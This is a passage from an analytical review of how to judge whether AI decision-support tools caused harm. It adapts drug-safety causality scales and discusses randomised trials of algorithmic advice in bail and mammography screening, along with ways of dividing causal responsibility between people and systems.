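Most research on AI and causality assessment uses AI to assess whether drugs caused harm. *AI for Causality Assessment in Pharmacovigilance* (Ohta, Ota and Ohta, 2026) describes a planned review of this research that will exclude medical devices. The main attempt to apply drug-safety methods to AI is *Algorithmovigilance, lessons from pharmacovigilance* (Balendran, Benchoufi and colleagues, 2024). Embi proposed the term "algorithmovigilance" in 2021 for monitoring healthcare algorithms for adverse effects, as pharmacovigilance does for drugs.

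Balendran and colleagues propose replacing dechallenge and rechallenge with reproducibility tests, in which investigators find the exact conditions that produced an error and then vary them. Drug assessors also check whether another medicine could be to blame. For AI, Balendran and colleagues propose ablation studies, which test one component at a time to see which was responsible. The components include the scanner that acquired the image, the software that prepared the data and the human interpretation of the output.

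These tests mainly help explain why an output was wrong. They don't establish that anyone acted on it, and Balendran and colleagues don't turn them into a scored questionnaire. A scale for advice also has to cover the decision, so it needs some new questions, and nobody has tested the ones that follow.

**Timing.** To cause a reaction, a drug has to enter the body before the reaction starts. Similarly, advice has to reach the person before they decide, and the chart may not show whether it did. It records when the woman was discharged, but the doctor may have decided half an hour earlier. A label that the doctor first saw after deciding can't have prompted the decision, although it may have discouraged them from reconsidering.

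**Alternative causes.** The doctor's examination, a colleague's opinion or a long queue for the scanner could each have led to the same decision. Gallagher and colleagues complain that the wording of Naranjo's question about alternative causes makes it hard to answer "no" even for drugs. Answering "no" is harder still for advice, because the facts that led to the tool's error may have misled the doctor directly.

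**Prior reports.** A prior report is useful if the same version of the tool made the same kind of error and someone acted on the error. Balendran and colleagues propose a database of known adverse events for healthcare AI, which would make such reports easier to find.

**Dechallenge.** A hospital can check whether similar decisions change when the tool is switched off or its output is hidden, although it can't take back a label that a doctor has already seen. Wang and Baiocchi's proposed trials, in which some users lose the tool on staggered dates, would show whether decisions change, and an unplanned outage might give a rough idea.

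**Rechallenge** takes two steps. Investigators first run the same input through the same version to see whether the output returns, as Balendran and colleagues suggest. Then they show the case to clinicians who don't know how it ended, some with the tool's output and some without, and compare their decisions. The second step is new, and it matters because doctors may all ignore an error even if the tool repeats it every time.

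**Dose-response.** The closest equivalent to a label's dose is its prominence or the confidence it expresses. If doctors skip more scans when "low risk" appears in a green banner than when it appears in small type, that suggests the label influences them. The analogy is loose, because an output that expresses too much confidence might make some doctors more suspicious.

**Confirmation of exposure.** A blood test can show how much of a drug a patient absorbed. The equivalent for AI advice is a log of what appeared on the screen and whether the doctor opened it, though even a good log can't prove that the doctor read the advice. Angioni and Di Bello include exposure to an AI output among the requirements for their proposed category of adverse event.

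### Scoring the woman's case

The table adapts all ten Naranjo questions and keeps their point values, with "don't know" scoring 0. It scores the woman's case twice. In the first, the investigator has only an ordinary chart, with the note "embolism unlikely, sent home" and a mention of a tender chest muscle. In the second, the hospital has kept full records. The doctor ordered a scan at 1.52 pm, opened the label at 2.01 and cancelled the scan at 2.03, and no test result or colleague's opinion arrived in between. The hospital has also compared decisions made with the label shown and with it hidden, re-run the tool and given the case to blinded clinicians.

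| Adapted question | Yes / no | Published or new | Ordinary chart | Full records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Do earlier reports describe this error misleading someone? | +1 / 0 | partly published | don't know, 0 | no, 0 |
| 2. Did the doctor see the output before deciding? | +2 / −1 | new | don't know, 0 | yes, +2 |
| 3. Do such decisions change when the tool is off or hidden? | +1 / 0 | new | don't know, 0 | yes, +1 |
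| 4. Does the same input reproduce the output, and does showing it lead blinded clinicians to the same decision? | +2 / −1 | first half published | don't know, 0 | yes, +2 |
| 5. Could something else have led to the decision on its own? | −1 / +2 | partly published | yes, −1 | no, +2 |
| 6. Does an uninformative label lead clinicians to the same decision? | −1 / +1 | new | don't know, 0 | don't know, 0 |
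| 7. Do logs confirm that the doctor opened the output? | +1 / 0 | partly published | don't know, 0 | yes, +1 |
| 8. Is the decision more common when the output is more prominent or confident? | +1 / 0 | new | don't know, 0 | don't know, 0 |
| 9. Has this doctor followed similar wrong outputs before? | +1 / 0 | new | don't know, 0 | don't know, 0 |
| 10. Does objective evidence confirm the harm? | +1 / 0 | as in Naranjo | yes, +1 | yes, +1 |
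| **Total** | | | **0, doubtful** | **9, definite** |

With the ordinary chart, eight of the ten answers are "don't know". The verdict of "doubtful" mostly reflects what the hospital failed to record, though it sounds like a finding in the tool's favour. The WHO-UMC categories make the missing evidence clearer. The case would be "conditional" if the hospital could still retrieve the logs and "unassessable" if it had deleted them.

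Drug assessors also often lack the information to answer a causality scale's questions. *Utilization of the Naranjo scale to evaluate adverse drug reactions* (Murali, Suppes and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 1,676 reactions at a children's hospital and found that four of the scale's ten questions were answered "unknown" more than 85% of the time. For AI, even researchers often don't collect the data needed to answer the adapted questions. *AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems in Primary Care*, a 2026 review, found that none of its 11 studies reported how often clinicians agreed with the AI or overrode it.

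*A tailor-made approach for causality assessment for ADR reports* (2018) describes a drug-safety tool that leaves out questions the assessor has no information to answer, so missing records don't count in the suspect's favour. But if an investigator did the same with the woman's ordinary chart, only questions 5 and 10 would be left, and they couldn't support any verdict.

### A decision that nobody can undo

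Dechallenge works for a rash because the rash can fade, but the woman's death is irreversible. Rechallenge isn't possible either, because the doctor can't make the same decision again without knowing how it ended. On the original Naranjo scale, an irreversible event after a single dose can't score points for dechallenge, rechallenge, placebo or dose-response. Those are worth 5 of the 13 points, so the highest possible total is 8, which is too low for a verdict of "definite".

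*Use of case reports and the Adverse Event Reporting System* (Selvaraj, Chairez and colleagues, 2013) examined whether drugs for Crohn's disease had caused a rare lymphoma in 37 patients. The lymphoma killed 24 of the 26 patients whose outcome was known. Every drug scored 1 or 2 on the Naranjo scale, which counts as "possible". These drugs included immune suppressants with known links to other lymphomas, as well as ordinary antibiotics. The WHO-UMC scale also rated every drug "possible". Only a third scale, by Kramer and colleagues, separated the two groups, rating the antibiotics "unlikely" because they had been used for decades without any link to lymphoma.

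Investigators can expect these scales to rate most deaths after AI advice as "possible." Mouton and colleagues' assessors reported that they didn't know how to continue through the Liverpool flowchart when the patient had died or the doctors hadn't withdrawn the drug.

The adapted questions avoid the problem by looking at other decisions. In the version with full records, the woman's case scored 3 points for dechallenge and rechallenge because other doctors, with other patients or with a copy of her chart, behaved differently when they saw the label. That is evidence of general causation, meaning that the label can change this kind of decision. An assessor who accepted only evidence about this doctor and this patient would subtract those 3 points, leaving 6, or "probable". Both readings are defensible, but the investigator should say which one the verdict uses.

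After a patient dies, the effect of advice is easier to test than the effect of a drug, because the doctor is still working, probably with the same tool. Comparing the doctor's decisions with the label hidden and visible comes close to a real dechallenge. The doctor may have become more cautious since the death, though, so records from before then would be better.

### What a total hides

Suppose that, in the case with full records, the pathologist concludes that the clot formed the day after the woman went home. A scan in the emergency department would have found nothing, so the label didn't cause her death. Her total is still 9, which counts as "definite", because none of the ten questions asks whether a scan would have saved her.

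Now suppose the clot was there all along but, according to the log, the doctor opened the label only after cancelling the scan. Question 2 drops from +2 to −1. If the assessor still finds no other explanation in the chart, the total is 6, and the label is rated a "probable" cause even though it can't have prompted the cancellation.

This happens because points add up, while advice causes harm only if every link between the two holds. Most of the questions about a drug concern the same link, from the drug to the reaction, so strong evidence on one can reasonably make up for weak evidence on another. With advice, proof that the doctor followed the label doesn't establish that the label caused harm if the scan would have been useless anyway.

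Grading each link separately would be safer. In the woman's case, an assessor might then rate it certain that the output was wrong, probable that it changed the decision, and possible that the death was preventable. The overall verdict can't be stronger than the weakest of these grades, and it will often be weaker, because all three links have to be true.

*From model failure to system harm* (Sebin and Karaman Sebin, 2026) proposes a similar separation for tracing risk. Its five stages are a weakness in the data or design, the AI's behaviour, the response of users and workflow, the effect on a decision or the wider system, and harm. The paper doesn't grade the likelihood of causation at each stage, but a file that followed these stages would at least show the stage at which the evidence stopped.

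### Tool, user and setting

In Dx3, an approach to drug safety published in 2022, the assessor considers three things separately: whether the drug tends to cause this event, whether the patient was already prone to it, and whether the drug and this patient together could have produced it. The evidence for each can be strong, good or moderate. Dx3 has no total score and does not require a one-word verdict.

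A plausible mechanism counts as strong evidence about the drug, statistics that suggest causation count as good evidence, and a correlation alone counts as moderate evidence. Evidence about the patient is strong if the patient has a personal predisposition to the event, including one caused by other drugs, and good if the patient belongs to a group with a known physical susceptibility. Evidence about the combination is strong if there is a plausible account of how this drug could harm this patient, or if repeated dechallenge or rechallenge shows that the drug made the difference. A single positive dechallenge or rechallenge is only good evidence.

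One of the approach's worked examples concerns a 13-year-old boy who fell into a coma hours after a single dose of ivermectin, an antiparasitic drug, and recovered within two days. Nobody would give him a second dose to test whether the drug was the cause. But he had mutations in a gene that normally helps keep the drug out of the brain, which offered a plausible explanation of how it had harmed him in particular.

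Dx3 differs most from WHO-UMC in how it treats a patient who was already at risk. Under WHO-UMC, an event is usually rated no higher than "possible" if the patient's disease could also explain it. A predisposition doesn't rule out the drug as a cause under Dx3, because the drug may have triggered the event in a vulnerable patient.

An investigator could adapt this to advice by examining the tool, the user and the setting. For the woman's case, the file might contain:

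- **Tool:** a known reason why it underestimates risk in patients like her, such as training data with few young women, and figures showing that its labels reduce scans.
- **User:** signs that the doctor was prone to this decision, such as little experience with clots or an early suspicion of a strained muscle.
- **Setting:** how the tool and the doctor met, for example a label that appeared at the end of a night shift while the doctor was still wavering.

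This new version differs from the original by giving the third heading to the setting. Its main advantage is that the doctor's existing inclination to send the woman home doesn't automatically clear the tool. But the label might still have made no difference if the doctor had already decided. The Dx3 checklist is also meant more to show assessors' reasoning than to bring them to the same answer, so two investigators could fill it in carefully and still disagree. It would cover only the decision, and whether the missed scan killed her would need a separate assessment.

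### Counting a change in reasoning as an adverse event

All of these methods start after something has gone wrong and depend on somebody noticing and reporting it. Balendran and colleagues want patients, clinicians, hospitals and developers to be able to report an "adverse AI-system reaction", along with the events leading up to it and the working conditions. They note that current reports are typically automatic logs, which may contain little about the clinical setting. Sebin and Karaman Sebin find that reports on devices already in use rarely separate the AI's contribution from that of the hardware, the data transfer, the workflow and the user.

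Some researchers have begun to look directly for harm that occurs through people's decisions. The 2026 trial protocol *A WeChat-based, expert knowledge-constrained artificial intelligence health education intervention* lists misunderstood health information, inappropriate self-care and delayed medical consultation among the possible adverse events for surgical patients. The researchers can count a misunderstanding as a serious adverse event if it delays treatment and the patient suffers substantial harm.

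Angioni and Di Bello would go further and count some changes in a clinician's reasoning before any patient is hurt. They define a "Cognitive Adverse Event" as a measurable change in clinical decision-making that an AI system induces or facilitates and that makes a suboptimal decision more likely, whether or not the output was correct. It has five requirements:

- The clinician saw an AI output.
- There is a documentable change from the clinician's earlier reasoning, or from a plausible baseline.
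- The change matters clinically.
- It is attributable to the interaction between the human and the AI.
- It was reversible, a near miss, potentially harmful or actually harmful.

Angioni and Di Bello give the example of a patient with unusual chest pain, indigestion and mild breathlessness. The clinician is considering reflux, anxiety and a heart problem, and then reads a fluent AI output about reflux and anxiety. The heart problem stays on the list, but the clinician stops acting on it and puts off the electrocardiogram. They call this "diagnostic narrowing" and suggest measuring it by comparing the clinician's list of diagnoses before and after the output.

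The proposed classification has four levels. At the first, the clinician quickly corrects a mild distortion. At the second, the decision changes, but someone catches the change before the decision is carried out. At the third, a relevant error or omission affects the patient or could do so. At the fourth, the team has come to depend on the AI. This last level describes a wider problem, but not necessarily a worse one for any patient, so the four levels don't form a single scale of severity.

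If a colleague had noticed the woman's cancelled scan and reordered it, her case would have been at the second level, and the hospital would have learned about the label's influence while she was alive. This is the proposal's greatest strength, because the step from output to decision leaves the least evidence after a death.

The proposal doesn't remove the problem of attribution. Its fourth requirement is that the change came from the interaction with the AI, which is what an investigator is trying to establish. A before-and-after comparison helps, but clinicians also drop diagnoses because they have had more time to think. Allowing a "plausible baseline" lets a hospital record an event with no note of the clinician's earlier reasoning, and the attribution then depends on what other clinicians usually do.

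It may also be hard to tell a harmful change from a useful one, because good advice narrows a list of diagnoses too. Angioni and Di Bello exclude narrowing that is clinically appropriate, but reviewers who know how a case ended may be poor judges of what was appropriate at the time. Angioni and Di Bello also concede that prompting clinicians to write down their reasoning could change how they reason, or that clinicians could come to do it without thinking.

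The idea has a partial precedent in European law, which already counts an inappropriate patient-management decision as an adverse event in performance studies of laboratory tests. But the law requires the decision itself to be inappropriate, while Angioni and Di Bello's definition requires only that a suboptimal decision became more likely. A hospital can rarely tell that from one case, so it would have to compare many decisions made with and without the AI.

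## Evidence from trials and large sets of cases

The most reliable way to compare decisions made with and without an AI is to choose at random which cases get its advice. Suppose a hospital shows the emergency tool's label for a random half of patients with chest pain and hides it for the rest. The two halves should otherwise be alike, so any difference between them too big to be chance comes from showing the label. People still make every decision, so a hospital or court can run such a trial even where the law requires a human to decide.

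Counting deaths in the two halves would show whether the label helps or hurts patients overall, but not whether it improves decisions. A tool could leave deaths unchanged while sending hundreds more people for scans they didn't need. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025) develops a way to count both failures to act when action was needed and unnecessary actions, and uses it to compare a human deciding alone, a human with AI advice, and the AI deciding alone.

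The example is bail in Dane County, Wisconsin. At a first hearing, a judge either releases an arrested person on a promise to return, known as a signature bond, or requires a cash deposit. The judge can err by giving a signature bond to someone who then commits a crime, or by requiring cash from someone who would have caused no trouble.

### Outcomes that nobody gets to see

The court can count only the first mistake, because once the judge has demanded cash, nobody learns what that person would have done on a signature bond. This is the selective labels problem, in which the decision determines which outcomes can be observed. Emergency departments have the same problem, since nobody learns whether a patient who had a scan would have survived without one.

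To see how a randomised trial gets around the problem, let D = 0 if the judge gives a signature bond and D = 1 if the judge demands cash. Let Y(0) = 1 if the person would commit a new crime on a signature bond, and Y(0) = 0 if not. The cost of the judge's mistakes is then

R = P(Y(0) = 1, D = 0) + ℓ × P(Y(0) = 0, D = 1)

The first term is the share of cases in which the judge gives a signature bond to someone who then offends. The second is the share in which the judge demands cash needlessly, and ℓ is how bad that mistake is compared with the first. If ℓ = 1, R is the share of wrong decisions.

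Nobody can calculate R, because the second term is invisible. But Ben-Michael and colleagues prove that a trial reveals the *difference* in R between judges with and without advice:

R(with advice) − R(without) = ΔP(Y = 1, D = 0) − ℓ × ΔP(Y = 0, D = 0)

Here Y is what the person actually did, and Δ is the share in cases where the judge saw the recommendation minus the share in cases where the judge didn't. Every term now concerns people on signature bonds, whose behaviour the court can observe.

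This works because random assignment gives both groups the same proportion of people who would stay out of trouble. Each of them either gets a signature bond or has to pay needlessly. In an invented example, judges without advice give signature bonds to 600 such people in every 1,000 cases, and to 150 people who offend. With advice, the figures are 590 and 140. The advice has prevented 10 signature bonds for people who offend, but it must have caused 10 more needless demands for cash. If the two mistakes are equally bad, the advice made no difference overall. If a needless demand is half as bad, the advice was worth the equivalent of 5 fewer signature bonds for people who offend per 1,000 cases.

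The method assumes that the recommendation affects the arrested person only through the judge's decision. This assumption would fail if the judge mentioned the score in court and the person behaved differently as a result. The method also assumes that advice in one case doesn't influence the judge's decision in the next.

No group in the trial had the AI deciding alone, but analysts can work out what it would have recommended in every case. When the AI and the judge agree, they make the same mistakes, which cancel out in the comparison. When the AI recommends cash and the judge gives a signature bond, the outcome under the signature bond is known. The comparison lacks a needed outcome only when the AI recommends a signature bond and the judge demands cash. Ben-Michael and colleagues therefore calculate a range for the difference between the AI and the judge, which is narrow if such cases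 are rare.

### A risk score in a bail court

The tool in Dane County, the Public Safety Assessment, uses a person's age and criminal history to score the risk that they will miss court, commit a new crime or commit a violent one. A fixed formula then turns the scores into a recommendation. Ben-Michael and colleagues analysed interim data on 1,891 first arrests. The judge saw the recommendation in about half of these cases.

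| Tool recommended | Judge chose | Judge didn't see the recommendation | Judge saw it |
|---|---|---|---|
| signature bond | signature bond | 54.1% | 57.3% |
| cash | cash | 15.8% | 18.2% |
| cash | signature bond | 20.7% | 17.1% |
| signature bond | cash | 9.4% | 7.4% |

Seeing the recommendation raised agreement with it from 69.9% to 75.5%, a statistically significant increase. As with the simulated consultations in Spain, most of the agreement would have occurred anyway. The share of wrong decisions did not change significantly, whether the analysts counted missed court dates, new crimes or new violent crimes.

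The tool alone would have demanded cash needlessly more often than the judge did, especially from non-white arrestees. For violent crime, the judge alone did clearly better than the tool when a needless demand for cash was counted as at least about a third as bad as a missed offender. No weighting of these two errors that the researchers tried, from 0.01 to 100, clearly favoured the tool. Llama 3, a language model now more than two years old, was also harsher than the judge when given the same inputs.

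*Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Griffin, Danser and colleagues, 2024) reports the final results for hearings from mid-2017 to the end of 2019. The score clearly changed some decisions. Among people with a score of 5 out of 6 for new crime, 45% got a signature bond when the score was available, against 58% when it wasn't. But 28% of people in the group with scores committed a new crime, against 27% in the group without, a difference that could easily be chance. Missed court dates, violent crime and days in jail before trial didn't differ significantly between the groups either.

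Griffin and colleagues offer two tentative explanations. The score may not have been good at telling risky people from safe ones in Dane County, and bail may deter hardly anyone. They estimate that only about 5% of arrested people would misbehave on a signature bond but not if they had to deposit cash. The score changed decisions, but this seldom affected the outcome.

That estimate also shows a weakness in the formula for R, which counts cash bail as the right decision for anyone who would offend if released on a signature bond, even if they would also offend on cash bail. Ben-Michael and colleagues acknowledge this. A fuller measure would be based on what each person would do under both decisions, but it would need stronger assumptions.

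The Dane County result doesn't seem unusual. *Man and Machine* (2026), a review of research on AI in judicial decisions, describes the effect of such tools on bail and sentencing as "modest or nonexistent".

### Predicting the effect of a new model from old trials

Developers update their models much faster than anyone can run trials. Zhang, Skalnes and colleagues (2026), in *Bounding the Causal Impact of ML-assisted Decision-Making via Counterfactual Correctness*, propose a way to estimate the effect of a new model from a trial of earlier ones. Their central assumption is that correct predictions do no harm. If t is the true answer in a person's case, w is any wrong answer, and Y is how things turn out for that person (higher is better), then for every person

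Y(model predicts t) ≥ Y(model predicts w)

This has to hold whatever each model's general record.

The researchers run the new model on the records of everyone in the old trial. When the new model is right about a case that an old model got wrong, the outcome should be at least as good as the average for similar people under that old model, which gives a lower limit. When the new model is wrong about a case that an old model got right, the same reasoning gives an upper limit.

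Zhang and colleagues assume that when the two models make the same prediction, people trust the model with the better record more. Its correct predictions therefore help at least as much as the other model's, and its wrong ones do at least as much harm. They also assume that a neutral output, such as no alert, has the same effect whatever the model's record. If neither assumption applies to a case, they use the best and worst possible outcomes. Averaging over everyone gives a range for the new model's effect.

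A test of the method used simulated judges and defendants based on the Dane County data. Outcomes ranged from 0 to 1, where 1 meant the defendant came to court without having had to pay bail.

| New model | Earlier evidence | Estimated range | True value | Width of range | Width with a 2025 method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| alerts judges about 80% of people | trial of a model with alerts for 28% | 0.43 to 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.33 | 0.70 |
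| retrained, with alerts for 46% | the same trial | 0.62 to 0.74 | 0.73 | 0.12 | 0.36 |
| alerts for scores above 3 | records from before any tool | 0.62 to 0.76 | 0.70 | 0.14 | 0.28 |
| alerts for scores above 1 | records from before any tool | 0.35 to 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.45 | 0.80 |

The range always contained the true value, but it was wide when the new model raised many alerts that nobody had tested.

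Trial data can refute the central assumption. Researchers take the cases where two trialled models disagreed and one was right. If people randomly assigned to the model that was wrong did better on average than those assigned to the model that was right, the assumption is false. If the data pass this test, that doesn't prove the assumption, because the test compares averages and the assumption is about every individual.

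Zhang and colleagues note that the assumption can fail when doctors act against the prediction. It can also fail in cases of overdiagnosis, because a patient with a harmless cancer would have been better off with a wrong prediction of "no cancer".

Bail could produce similar failures that the test would not detect. Suppose that of every five people who would miss court on a signature bond, only one would turn up if required to deposit cash. The simulation assigns a loss of 1 to missing court and a loss of 0.1 to having to pay bail. A correct alert that leads to bail then produces a net gain of 0.9 for the person who turns up and a loss of 0.1 for each of the other four. The average is a gain of 0.1 per person, so the assumption would pass the test even though correct alerts left four in five people worse off.

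The method also needs the true answer for everyone in the trial. It therefore suits diagnoses that later tests can settle, but not bail decisions, where the answer is unknown for anyone who had to pay bail (the selective labels problem). When Zhang and colleagues hid those answers in the third simulation, the range widened from 0.14 to 0.20 and still contained the true value, though the method no longer guaranteed that it would.

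These ranges may help a hospital decide whether to install an update, but a developer can't use them to argue that a correct output did no harm in a particular case, because the method assumes that correct outputs do no harm.

### When earlier advice changes later judgement

Someone who has used a tool for months may decide differently even when its output is hidden, so the cases without advice in a randomised trial may not show what people would do if the tool didn't exist. Wang and Baiocchi define four effects that a trial should distinguish. The table gives invented figures for the share of clots that doctors catch.

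| Doctor's experience with the tool | Label hidden today | Label shown today |
|---|---|---|
| none | 80% | 86% |
| a year of daily use | 70% | 82% |

The *immediate* effect, on doctors who have never used the tool, is a gain of 6 points (86 − 80). The *habituation* effect, from getting used to the label, is a loss of 4 points (82 − 86). Together they make up the *global* effect of having the tool, a gain of 2 points (82 − 80). The *skilling* effect is the effect of a year with the tool on unaided judgement, here a loss of 10 points (70 − 80).

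Suppose the hospital introduced the tool a year ago and now hides the label for a random half of patients. It would compare 82% with the label to 70% without it and credit the tool with a gain of 12 points, when the true gain is 2. Although the trial is properly randomised, it overstates the gain because the doctors in its comparison group have already lost some of their skill.

Trials that randomise each decision from the first day can mislead too, because everyone gets only part of the exposure they would get in normal use. Suppose a tool for yes-or-no decisions is right 80% of the time, and users follow it 20 percentage points more often after long exposure. In 100 cases, they gain 16 correct decisions when the tool is right and lose 4 when it is wrong, a net gain of 12. Wang and Baiocchi's formula implies that a trial showing the advice in only half of cases would record about 6 of those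 12. Growing reliance can therefore improve decisions on average while making each wrong output more likely to cause harm.

The bail trial had this design, since the same officials saw the score at some hearings and not at others. They could have learned what scores certain records tended to get and used that knowledge at hearings without the score, which would have made the score's effect look smaller. An earlier analysis found no sign of this spillover, but Wang and Baiocchi point out that the test may have been too weak to detect it.

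The paper's proposed design, which staggers start and stop dates across users, avoids the estimation bias but requires a trial too large for most hospitals to run alone. In simulations where automation bias grew over time, the design estimated the global effect more accurately than randomising each decision only with more than about 175 decision-makers when habituation was strong, and more than about 3,700 when it was weak.

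Repeated exposure also makes it harder to define what "without the label" means for one patient. It could mean the same doctor on the same day with the label hidden, or a doctor who had never had the tool. If a year of "low risk" labels has made the doctor lose the habit of asking about swollen calves, hiding today's label might change nothing. The tool might then have affected the woman with chest pain by changing the doctor's habits, even though today's label made no difference to her.

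### AI-supported mammography in Sweden

The largest trial considered here concerns breast cancer screening. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) compares screening with AI support to standard screening, in which two radiologists read every mammogram. According to Lund University, the AI gave each mammogram a risk score, which determined whether one or two radiologists would read it, and marked suspicious findings for the radiologists. The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening* reports that 53,043 women were screened with AI support and 52,872 without.

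The main outcome was interval cancer, meaning a cancer that screening didn't detect and that doctors diagnosed before the next round or within two years of the last one. HealthDay's *AI-Supported Mammography Screening Noninferior to Double Reading for Interval Cancer Rate* (2026) reports a rate of 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI support and 1.76 without. About 82 women had interval cancer with AI support and 93 without, a difference of 12%. The difference was not statistically significant, and with numbers this small, chance alone could easily produce a gap of 11. The trial did show that AI support was not meaningfully worse, which is what the researchers had set out to show.

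According to Diagnostic Imaging (2026), screening caught 80.5% of cancers with AI support and 73.8% without, a statistically significant difference in sensitivity. Specificity, the share of women without cancer who were correctly cleared, was 98.5% in both groups.

Together, these figures imply that screening found about 338 cancers with AI support and 262 without. So the AI group had about 76 more cancers found at screening but only 11 fewer interval cancers. Random assignment should have given both groups about the same number of cancers at the start. Apart from chance, the rest of the extra cancers would presumably have come to light after the follow-up ended, or never. Finding a cancer earlier may save a life, but finding one that would never have come to light is overdiagnosis, and these figures don't show how many of each there were.

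About 82 women screened with AI support had an interval cancer. The AI could have contributed to some of these misses. A low score would have sent a mammogram to only one radiologist when a second might have spotted the tumour, or a radiologist might have passed over an area because the AI hadn't marked it.

We can't tell from the totals how often this happened. They would have been the same if the AI had prevented 11 interval cancers and caused none, or prevented 41 and caused 30. For a woman with an interval cancer in the AI group, the general limits on the probability of necessity run from 0% to 100%. Experiments with planted errors have found that even very experienced radiologists follow wrong suggestions, so it would be surprising if the AI had caused no misses, even if it reduced the total.

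To find out whether it was, an investigator would need her risk score, the number of radiologists who read her mammogram and any marks the AI made. Several pairs of radiologists could then read the same images without the AI and without knowing what happened to her. If most pairs would have called her back, the AI's involvement probably mattered. If hardly any would have, the tumour was probably not visible yet.

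### Using group results in a single case

In a single case, a trial most directly provides evidence of general causation. The bail trial showed that the score can change decisions, and its figures also give a starting probability that the score changed the decision about a particular person. Among people who scored 5 for new crime, 55% had to deposit cash when the score was available and 42% when it wasn't. If the score never led an official to drop a cash requirement for such people, 24% of those who had to deposit cash would not have had to without the score (0.13 / 0.55). For a particular person, that probability would be higher if the official had cited the score in a note.

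Group results can also put an upper limit on the probability that a score caused a particular harm. Suppose someone with a low score is released on a signature bond and commits a crime, and the victim blames the score. About 27% of people commit a new crime, but only about 5% would commit one if released on a signature bond but not if they had to deposit cash. On those figures, cash bail would have prevented at most about one such crime in five, so the crime would probably have happened anyway, even if the official chose the signature bond because of the score.

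A trial that finds no average effect doesn't show that a tool is harmless, because harm to some people may cancel out benefit to others, or the trial may have been too small to detect the harm. In the earlier example of a quicker blood test, deaths rose from 5.8 to 7.4 per 1,000 patients. A trial would need roughly 40,000 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that increase, though linked-evidence modelling could predict it from smaller studies.

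The starting figure should also come from people similar to the person in the case. Screening missed a much larger share of cancers in women with extremely dense breasts, both with and without AI support. Diagnostic Imaging reports a sensitivity for these women of 71.1% with AI support and 60% without.

### Before-and-after comparisons

Most organisations never run a trial. They install a tool and compare the following year with the one before, which makes it hard to separate the tool's effect from everything else that changed. In Dane County, for example, a comparison of 2019 with 2020 could have attributed the effects of the COVID-19 pandemic to the score. Clark-Bernhardt (2019), in *End of randomization on PSA used during pre-trial initial appearance*, announced that the county would provide the score for every eligible defendant in custody from 3 January 2020. A timeline by the research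 organisation MDRC (2023) shows the COVID-19 shutdown beginning that March.

The tool can also change which outcomes get recorded. If false "low risk" labels lead doctors to order fewer scans, the hospital finds fewer clots. Some of the missed patients will recover, die at home or go to another hospital, so clots may appear to have become rarer in the hospital's records. The labels will look accurate too, because few of the mislabelled patients ever have a scan. By contrast, a Swedish region that switched to AI-supported screening and got the trial's results would find 29% more cancers at screening, even though the number of women with the disease had not changed.

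Comparisons over time also mix together different causes. If doctors miss more clots in the tool's second year than in its first, they may have stopped checking the labels, or the patients may have become harder to diagnose. Wang and Baiocchi's staggered dates would help separate these two explanations.

Without a trial, analysts can look for situations that come close to random assignment. Ben-Michael and colleagues cite studies that use the cut-off at which an algorithm's recommendation changes. If a tool shows "low risk" below a 5% chance of a clot, patients at 4.9% and 5.1% are nearly identical but get different labels, so the label probably explains any sharp difference in how often doctors scan them. Analysts can learn little from this comparison about patients far from the cut-off, such as someone the tool put at 1%. Other studies compare places that adopted a tool at different times,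 which works if those places would otherwise have changed in the same way.

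## Dividing causal responsibility between the person and the system

Suppose the evidence shows that the woman with chest pain died because the tool showed "low risk" and because the doctor then cancelled her scan. Her family, the hospital and the developer may still want to know how much the tool and the doctor each contributed. Researchers have proposed several ways to calculate each one's share of causal responsibility, which is different from blame or legal liability.

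### The person's share over many decisions

Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, look at how well the system's output predicts what people do. If an analyst who knows the output can predict every decision, the person added nothing. If the output is no help in predicting decisions, the person contributed everything. The person's share is

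share = H(Z | system's variables) / H(Z)

Here Z is the action taken, and H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty: H(Z) = −Σ p log₂ p, where p is the probability of each possible action. Entropy is 0 when a decision always goes the same way and 1 bit when it is equally likely to go either way. The top line is the uncertainty that remains once the analyst knows everything the system measured, concluded and recommended.

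Suppose the emergency tool labels 80% of patients "low risk" and 20% "high risk", and doctors scan 25% of the first group and 95% of the second. They scan 39% of patients overall, so the entropy of the scan decision is 0.965 bits. Once the label is known, the remaining entropy is 0.811 bits for "low risk" patients and 0.286 bits for "high risk" patients, a weighted average of 0.706 bits. The doctors' share of causal responsibility is therefore 0.706 / 0.965, or 73%.

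That share applies to the decision to scan, not to any death. It also counts all variation the label doesn't explain as the doctors' contribution, so a doctor who ignored the label and tossed a coin would get a 100% share.

More seriously, the ratio can't distinguish agreement from influence. In the simulated consultations in Spain, doctors who couldn't see the AI's diagnosis often reached the same one. The formula would attribute those decisions partly to the AI, which can't have affected them. When Douer and Meyer apply the model, they assume that the person and the system observe different, uncorrelated features of the case. This may be true of a radar operator and the system, but it is seldom true of a doctor and a tool that read the same chart.

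Douer and Meyer developed the model with autonomous weapons as their main example. They calculate that when the system is more than twice as good as the person at telling targets from other objects, and both weigh errors in the same way, a rational operator's share of causal responsibility falls below 20%. This holds even if the operator has the final say on every shot. They conclude that a rule requiring a human in the loop doesn't guarantee that the human will have much effect.

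### Predicted, measured and felt responsibility

*Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (Douer and Meyer, 2019) reports a laboratory test of the model in which 60 students played factory inspectors. Each item was a rectangle, and defective items tended to be longer. A red or green light showed how a system had classified the item, and the student then accepted or rejected it. The task was easy for half the students and hard for the rest, and every student worked with both an accurate and a less accurate system. Afterwards, the students answered questions about how much they had contributed, on a scale from 1 to 7.

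| Student's own accuracy | System's accuracy | Predicted share | Measured share | Felt responsibility (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| low | low | 69% | 77% | 4.3 |
| low | high | 12% | 46% | 2.5 |
| high | low | 87% | 85% | 4.9 |
| high | high | 47% | 60% | 3.9 |

The predictions assume that people use the system as well as possible. They were furthest from the actual results for students who were poor judges and had an accurate system. These students overrated their own ability and did worse than if they had simply followed the light.

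In a second experiment, 30 students who were also poor judges used two equally capable systems. One hardly ever missed a defect, but about half of its red lights were false alarms. The model predicted shares of 73% with that system and 12% with the other, and the measured shares were 85% and 43%.

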